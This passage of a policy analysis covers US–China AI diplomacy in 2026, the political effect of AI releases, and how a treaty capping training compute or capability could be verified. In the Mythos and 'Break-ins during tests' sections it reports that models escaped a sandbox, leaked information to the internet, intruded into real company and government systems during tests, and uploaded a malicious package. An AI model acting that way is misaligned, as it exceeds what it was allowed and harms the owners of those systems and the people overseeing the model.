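In 1994 Congress ended the duty to analyse and removed the clause barring court involvement. In 1998 it transferred ACDA's remaining role under the section to the Secretary of State, effective April 1999, when ACDA closed. Section 2576 in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title now contains only the first step of the old procedure. An agency preparing a budget or legislative proposal for a programme in one of the three categories must give the Secretary of State full and timely access to detailed information about its nature, scope and purpose. The section doesn't require anyone to analyse the information or send anything to Congress. It doesn't require publication either, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies comply.

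The law could cover much government work on AI. A programme for autonomous drones or a large military data centre would fall under the second category if it cost enough. The cost thresholds have not changed since 1975, when $250 million was worth roughly $1.5 billion in today's money, so they now cover much smaller projects than Congress intended. The third category is broader, since a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software is clearly technology with a potential military application. A request for money by the Department of Energy to train such a model, or by the Pentagon to buy access to one, would trigger the duty if the agency or the Secretary of State believed that the programme might significantly affect arms control policy or negotiations. A reluctant department could repeat Hammond's argument that the whole section is about weapons, but the words he interpreted are no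 longer in the law.

The Secretary could also use the section without new legislation. An official who suspected that a planned AI programme would complicate talks with China could declare that belief and ask for the details. The section itself sets no penalty for refusing. State Department staff would decide what to do with the answer.

A private company's release is outside the section, because no agency is proposing a programme. If a department later seeks money to buy the model, the duty applies to that request, which usually comes after the model has gone on sale. Zablocki's bill also proposed a separate rule that covers private sales. The draft in the file with Hoffmann's letter would have required officials to consider, before licensing an arms export, whether it might "prejudice the development of bilateral or multilateral arms control arrangements". Very similar words are in the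 Arms Export Control Act today, but they apply to articles on the official munitions list, which generally does not include general-purpose AI models.

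## Do AI releases make governments more willing to agree?

ACDA's analysts had to judge a weapon's effect on negotiations before anyone knew how the negotiations would go, but for one AI model there is now some record of what followed. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a small group of organisations. The American and Chinese governments had held no official AI dialogue since Donald Trump returned to office, but by 26 September they had agreed to keep talking and to open a line for reporting AI incidents. Officials said alarm over the model had prompted the first discussions. It probably did make both governments more willing to talk about AI. However, neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and the United States tightened its chip controls against China three days before the leaders met in November.

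### The release

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and some of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from general improvements that Anthropic had not aimed at hacking. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, reports that the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media software library. It also escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to let Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and five other organisations use it for defensive security work, promising them $100 million worth of usage.

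The announcement alarmed US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met the heads of the largest American banks about their weak points and then advised colleagues that the government should review future models. The AI industry objected, and in early May the White House assured companies in a memo that any review would be voluntary. Even a voluntary review was a change of direction. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the White House had denounced such regulation for more than a year before spending a month arguing over how to regulate the rollout of models like this one.

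In China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, few observers openly doubted the company's claims. A column in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold Mythos back. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried, because Chinese finance, energy and health care rely on open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, and the Glasswing partners would learn of those flaws and fix them first. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials, too, saw the model as a possible weapon.

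### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping had already discussed an emergency line for AI at Woodside, California, in 2023, and U.S. and Chinese delegations met in Geneva the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, May 2026) that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and steered the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two presidents did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

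Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line, and that these began before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Sullivan said that Washington's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks" and that the Chinese leadership also felt more urgency. Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had talked about "standard guardrails". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no such standard exists. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI.

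The dialogue began in September. On the 16th, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On the 20th, he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately respond (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). When Xi reached Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two days of talks ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

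Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries set up a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text called it an AI dialogue and put the exchange "in November 2026". Both governments promised a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

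Bessent gave the dialogue more substance on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump said in a speech at the regional summit that brought them there that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of the technology. A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announcement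 of what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would check this.

Nothing firmer had followed by 5 December. Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

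| Date in 2026 | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing summit | Holding a dialogue on AI |
| 20 September | US proposes incident alerts | Nothing |
| 25–26 September | Washington summit | Another exchange by November, and setting up an incident channel without public rules for its use |
| 19–20 November | Shenzhen summit | "Joint guardrails" that nobody has yet described |
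| 14–15 December | Miami summit | Not yet held |

None of these steps limits a model, a training run or a release. Either government could let the channel lapse without breaking a treaty.

Some specialists think talks should come before restrictions on releases. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, without trading concessions, and leaves release restrictions until the two sides trust each other more. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one commentator called the start of this institution-building one of the May summit's profound but less noticed results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful about talks, predicting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.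 McGuire recommended a narrow dialogue combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls.

### Whether Mythos caused the talks

The release of Mythos is not why the summits were scheduled. In November 2025, more than four months before the release, Trump announced that he had accepted an invitation to Beijing and that Xi would make a state visit to the United States later in 2026. During the May visit, officials on both sides spoke of up to four meetings that year, according to WOKV (2026). The other two would take place at the Asia-Pacific summit in China and the G20 in Miami, which both leaders had reason to attend anyway. At most, the release explains why the leaders discussed AI when they met.

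Even that could also be explained by a general improvement in relations. The United States and China had extended a trade truce and set up a Board of Trade. Their armed forces held a working group on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters in Shanghai later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes military engagement growing steadily over recent months. AI releases don't explain those meetings, and an AI dialogue might have resulted from the same improvement in relations. In May a senior American official compared the proposed AI line with the channels that Washington and Beijing already have in many other areas.

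The better evidence for an effect is what the Trump administration did at home. Soon after the Mythos announcement, it began to debate government reviews of American models, an idea it had rejected for more than a year. A model that could break into American banks gave it a reason to reconsider, unlike a thaw with China. Bessent, who had been alarmed by the threat to the banks, then led the talks with Beijing.

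The testimony crediting Mythos is weaker evidence than it seems. The officials spoke anonymously, days before a summit, when a new AI channel would have looked like an achievement. Sullivan had left office sixteen months earlier and had wanted this dialogue all along. Asia Times (2026) reports a different explanation from Chinese state media and commentators, who said that Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries on 17 July. The dates count against this explanation, because Beijing had confirmed in May that there would be a dialogue, and by 21 July Reuters was reporting plans for talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

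Mythos was also not the only model of its kind for long. By mid-May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was citing both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that had found weaknesses experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to reach a similar level soon. If Anthropic had never announced Mythos, another company's model would probably have alarmed officials just as much within months. The idea of an emergency line dates from 2023. The release most likely brought the line forward, perhaps by several months, and gave the two sides a concrete danger to discuss.

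### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026 the alarm came instead from AI models breaking into real computer systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models and data. They also got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

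The intrusions happened in the developers' own tests, not through releases, and would have happened even if no customer had ever used the models. Politically, they seem to have mattered at least as much as the Mythos announcement. On 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Xi's remarks at the White House on 24 September about keeping AI under human control closely matched what speakers had told the Council.

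Both governments were planning the US–China dialogue before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the break-ins cannot have started it. They may have determined its form, since a channel for "incidents" fits a model that escapes from a test better than it fits a product launch. They also led to commitments with deadlines, though within the United States. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, met officials to discuss an accord they had signed with the Trump administration. They agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an external auditor and announce how they would keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

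"Release" is an awkward unit for assessing political effects because a developer makes at least three decisions that other governments may react to: building and testing a model, telling the world what it can do, and giving people access. Anthropic told everyone what Mythos could do but gave access to very few, so the alarm in Beijing came from the description. If Anthropic had shared the model with the same partners in secret, Chinese officials would have had nothing to react to until the news leaked. The panel that Oppenheimer chaired in 1952 had the same distinction in mind when it advised postponing a test of the hydrogen bomb, because what mattered was when the other side learned that the weapon worked.

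Releases, unlike accidents, are planned and can be delayed, so an assessor could still use them to trigger a review. In the review, the assessor could ask what foreign governments already know from announcements, leaks and incidents, and what the release would add. For Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, the April announcement might already have had most of the political effect.

### Talking and racing at once

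The clearest case of a release that hardened attitudes is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best model OpenAI then sold. A week later Nvidia, the American chipmaker, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people in Washington took it as proof that the AI race with China was closer than they had thought. Amodei argued within days that the release made limits on chip sales to China more important.

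R1's effect on policy is harder to judge because a new president had just taken office. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek published the model, a week before the stock market fell. In February the United States refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. Vance would probably have given that warning without DeepSeek. R1 gave the administration a very visible reason to keep a position it already held.

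That position has lasted through the talks of 2026. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and that regulating it could let China overtake. In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, with Chinese cooperation, and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Beijing evidently wants to talk, but objects to an American plan for slowing down that would also keep China behind.

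American policy on chips shows the same split. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also runs the AI dialogue with China. Beijing threatened countermeasures. It would be wrong to blame an AI release for the rule, because it came during a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent and a dispute inside Trump's cabinet over chip sales. But the rule concerns the one subject that Chinese negotiators raised in Geneva in 2024 and that the American proposal of September 2026 left out.

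AI releases add most directly to the grievance over distillation, which is copying a model by training on its outputs. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, although its memo did not say that Beijing approved. Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly. Rivals can distill a model only if they can obtain its outputs, so every model on public sale gives new cause for dispute, while a restricted release largely avoids this.

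Bessent sees the danger from AI as a reason both to negotiate and to build faster. He said after Shenzhen that the military understanding would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

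### Voters and legislators

Releases could also affect agreements indirectly, by making the public and its representatives care about AI. Survey data loosely fit this idea. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 52 per cent in August 2023. It then stayed at about half through 2025, while far more capable models came out. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Yearly counts cannot separate the effect of one release from that of other news in the same period, which included GPT-4 and a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. Anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas hardly any member of the public has used Mythos Preview, which had its effect through bankers and officials.

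Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them that month, with opponents citing utility bills, water use and air pollution. Those complaints would be the same whatever the AI models inside could do. KJZZ's account of Trump's "joint guardrails" suggests another domestic motive. He announced them while under pressure over a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

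The same elections may make an agreement harder to deliver. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, and an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump now had less room to carry out whatever he promised Xi. A binding treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Danger, exclusion and the size of the lead

Demonstrated danger seems to push governments towards talking, especially when they share it. In Geneva the Americans described a loss of control nobody had yet seen, and the Chinese side dismissed it as academic. By 2026 a specific model, Mythos, had found real flaws, some of them in software both countries depend on. The American president and the state of trade relations had also changed, among other things, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The same demonstration also showed that the model could be used as a weapon. Axios noted before the Beijing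 summit that neither country could easily call for restraint while both were testing what frontier models could do in offensive cyber operations. In the compliance calculation, Mythos raised both the value of restraint and the gain from cheating, and governments' behaviour since then gives no sign that the value of restraint rose more.

It is less clear that denying a rival access to a model makes it more willing to agree. IDC's analysts concluded that China would have to rely on its own efforts. That gives Beijing a reason to build its own equivalent of Mythos and to be wary of any deal that would stop it. A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, worried that laboratories behind the frontier would no longer be able to distil the best models or even find out how they worked. The American ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June probably strengthened that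 fear. Exclusion also gives Beijing an argument to use with other countries. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China had proposed the organization a year earlier, so it was not a response to Mythos.

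Hugging Face, the company that suffered OpenAI's break-in, tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests and it turned to an open model from China. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a related point when he told the Security Council that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Anthropic's restriction gave the defenders who had access more time, and that may have been worth the resentment. An assessment would need to weigh that extra time against the resentment, and would benefit from better evidence of official Chinese opinion than consultants and technology columnists can supply.

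The size of the American lead may matter most, because a large lead makes talks feel safer to Washington but makes limits less attractive to Beijing. Bessent said in May that Washington was willing to discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). From China's side, a limit agreed at that point would make the gap permanent, much as a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles in 1970 would have frozen an American advantage. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

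Some Americans worry that Beijing will instead use its position as the weaker party to win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. When the American lead looked narrow after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Washington responded by competing harder. An incident line is one of the few arrangements that suit both governments whether the gap is wide or narrow, because it neither reduces the leader's advantage nor stops the follower from catching up.

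## Do releases make an agreement harder to verify?

A limit on how capable AI models may become would need inspectors, unlike an incident hotline. Most proposals for such a limit would have inspectors track AI chips and measure how much computing developers do with them. Releasing a new model hardly affects that work, but it weakens the limit, because rivals who have seen a capability demonstrated can often reproduce it with less computing power. Countries could then comply with a cap on training compute and still build the models it was meant to prevent.

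### Why inspectors would count chips

Software leaves few traces, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use at least 200,000 newer chips. Buildings that hold so many chips also use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find.

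Finding every data centre may still be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret sites, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, servers around the world could estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds. This would require fewer visits, but only if nobody can forge the replies.

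Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Under one method, a data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Another method, which needs no access to code, would let chips exchange data quickly within a group of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This second method comes close to what Coe and Vaynman found missing from most arms control, an inspection that reveals whether a party is complying and little else.

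### What each kind of check can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that a state has declared and finding any that it has not. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, it describes six largely independent kinds of check, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all of them.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
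|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip has done | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
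| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate computers that both sides trust | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a state's account | Accomplices may lie well | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other states cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

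Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the methods it examines need years of development, although engineers could probably design and test one, a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years. Physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a treaty signed next year would rely on inspectors inside data centres, spies and insiders willing to talk. Many governments would find the inspectors the hardest to accept.

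A popular release gives inspectors more to do. Companies need chips to serve customers, and according to one estimate in Transformer's article, this takes up 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing. Most proposals permit this use, so inspectors have to distinguish it from training at each new data centre built to meet demand. This mainly adds work rather than making verification impossible in principle, and limits on data exchange between groups of chips would reduce that work.

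Baker and colleagues also point out that even if states could prove that a developer had used fewer than a set number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger, which inspectors can't do. Releases mainly affect this second problem.

### A treaty with a low limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains MIRI's full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or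 their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

Models already on the market exceed the ban by a wide margin.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with open weights (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Less than 100 |

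The last row comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that many of the models took far less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Each of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

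By a rough calculation, the largest group of chips that the chip rule leaves unmonitored could not break the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in any useful time. It could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 25 days. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 A100s in 95 days, each chip did about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and You's estimate for an H100 is about three times that. A thousand H100s would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days, while the largest unmonitored group, 16 chips, would take almost seven years.

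Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They also say that governments lack the political will to do so, and that better AI or new training methods could make the plan less effective. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A government could reasonably object that such low limits would forbid a lot of harmless training.

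### How a cap loses its effect

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so developers need less compute each year to reach a fixed level of ability. If the amount falls threefold a year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a model as capable as one that first took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In general, if the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years the cap permits a model as capable as one that first took *r*ᵗ times as much compute as the cap allows.

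| Yearly fall in compute needed | Permitted after two years | Permitted after four years | Years until the cap permits a model that first took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| Fivefold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 |

The threefold rate is an assumption, and recent evidence suggests that the real rate may now be higher. McCandlish's figure means that Anthropic improved on earlier models without enormous training runs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Neither fact gives a yearly rate, because the speed of development also depends on how many chips and people a company has.

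The coalition could lower the cap every year to compensate, but then it would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. At the threefold rate, a model that first took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² after 4.2 years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in less than a month. By then the treaty would allow the training run without approval and no inspector would check those chips, so verification would fail even if every check in the treaty worked as designed.

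All of this would happen without any releases, as long as research continued. A release adds to it by helping rivals catch up. Their engineers learn that a capability is reachable and can stop using compute on approaches that don't work. How the model works through a problem sometimes suggests how its developer trained it, and rivals can also train their own models on its outputs.

Companies guard their methods more closely than their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews that Anthropic provided, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap". Anthropic still sells access to its models, so it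 evidently thinks the explanation would help rivals more than access to the models does. Inspectors would want to see much the same information, so verification would face the conflict between transparency and security that has blocked earlier arms control.

The best attempt to measure how much followers gain is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which combines estimates from several groups. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The article suggests that the full benefit of following is probably slightly larger, because Chinese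 developers can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about promising techniques or obtain stolen secrets. None of these three requires a release.

IFP's figures allow a rough conversion of time into compute. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, a fourfold advantage is worth 6.5 months, assuming ability rises steadily with each multiplication of compute. If a model first took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a treaty caps everyone at 10²⁴, general progress alone lets a follower match the model within the cap after two years. If what the follower learns also cuts the compute needed fourfold, it needs 2.25 × 10²⁴ at the start and gets under the cap in about nine months. That knowledge therefore saves 15 months under the cap, compared with 6.5 months without one. Followers who can't catch up by using more chips benefit more from what they learn.

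These numbers illustrate how the effect works but are too uncertain for a forecast. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and the 6.5 months cover all American releases, so they do not measure any one model's contribution. Epoch also dates models by public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the article adds about two months to the American lead.

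A release gives rivals limited help, because they can learn from a model only what its developer already knew. General progress, by contrast, continues and compounds for as long as research does. If governments are negotiating a cap, the releases that matter most are those shortly before it takes effect, because they determine how close to the frontier each signatory starts.

Holding models back longer would delay this effect. ChinaTalk's article argues that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap between the two would stay about the same or widen. The American companies would keep improving their models in private.

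### Limits on research itself

The MIRI draft also restricts research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification, to keep better methods from weakening the cap. Inspectors would find this part much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an analysis by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent and around 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

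Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and some of the most important advances only show their value at large scale. Anyone pushing the frontier therefore eventually needs more chips, which helps inspectors. It also helps that few people have the skills. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter, though counts range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. He also guesses, speculatively by his own account, that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Even a law that inspectors enforce imperfectly could therefore keep the cap effective for much longer.

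Scher lists 28 ways to verify an agreement, many of which have precedents in other fields. American regulators have stationed permanent inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A whistleblower scheme for financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. A right of inspection is less useful if governments are reluctant to use it, as they probably would be with AI laboratories.

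Releases affect limits on research more directly than they affect limits on chips. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and Scher expects its share to grow substantially within several years. Once a model can do the work of a researcher, counting human experts is a poor way to measure how much research is going on, and small models that run on ordinary computers are especially hard to detect. Scher therefore includes measures to stop such models from spreading, though these prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher also lists monitoring by developers, who can check customers' requests for forbidden research if they still host the model. Anyone who copies the model can use it without this monitoring.

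### Measuring ability instead of compute

A cap on compute loses its effect over time because the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. A limit on capability would avoid this problem if states could agree on how to measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers show it a text that it did not see in training, note the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all *N* tokens:

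log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 100 per cent would score 0. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on geometric average, and the third model about 47 per cent.

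Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

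The main advantage of a fixed score over a cap on compute is that it would not lose its effect as training became more efficient. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason, though he doubted it was exactly the right measure.

But a developer can reach a fixed score suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI 2.7 years at the old rate, but at the new rate it takes less than five months, which is shorter than most treaty negotiations.

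Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a smaller extent. If a backlog did cause the fall, the fall could slow once the backlog is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

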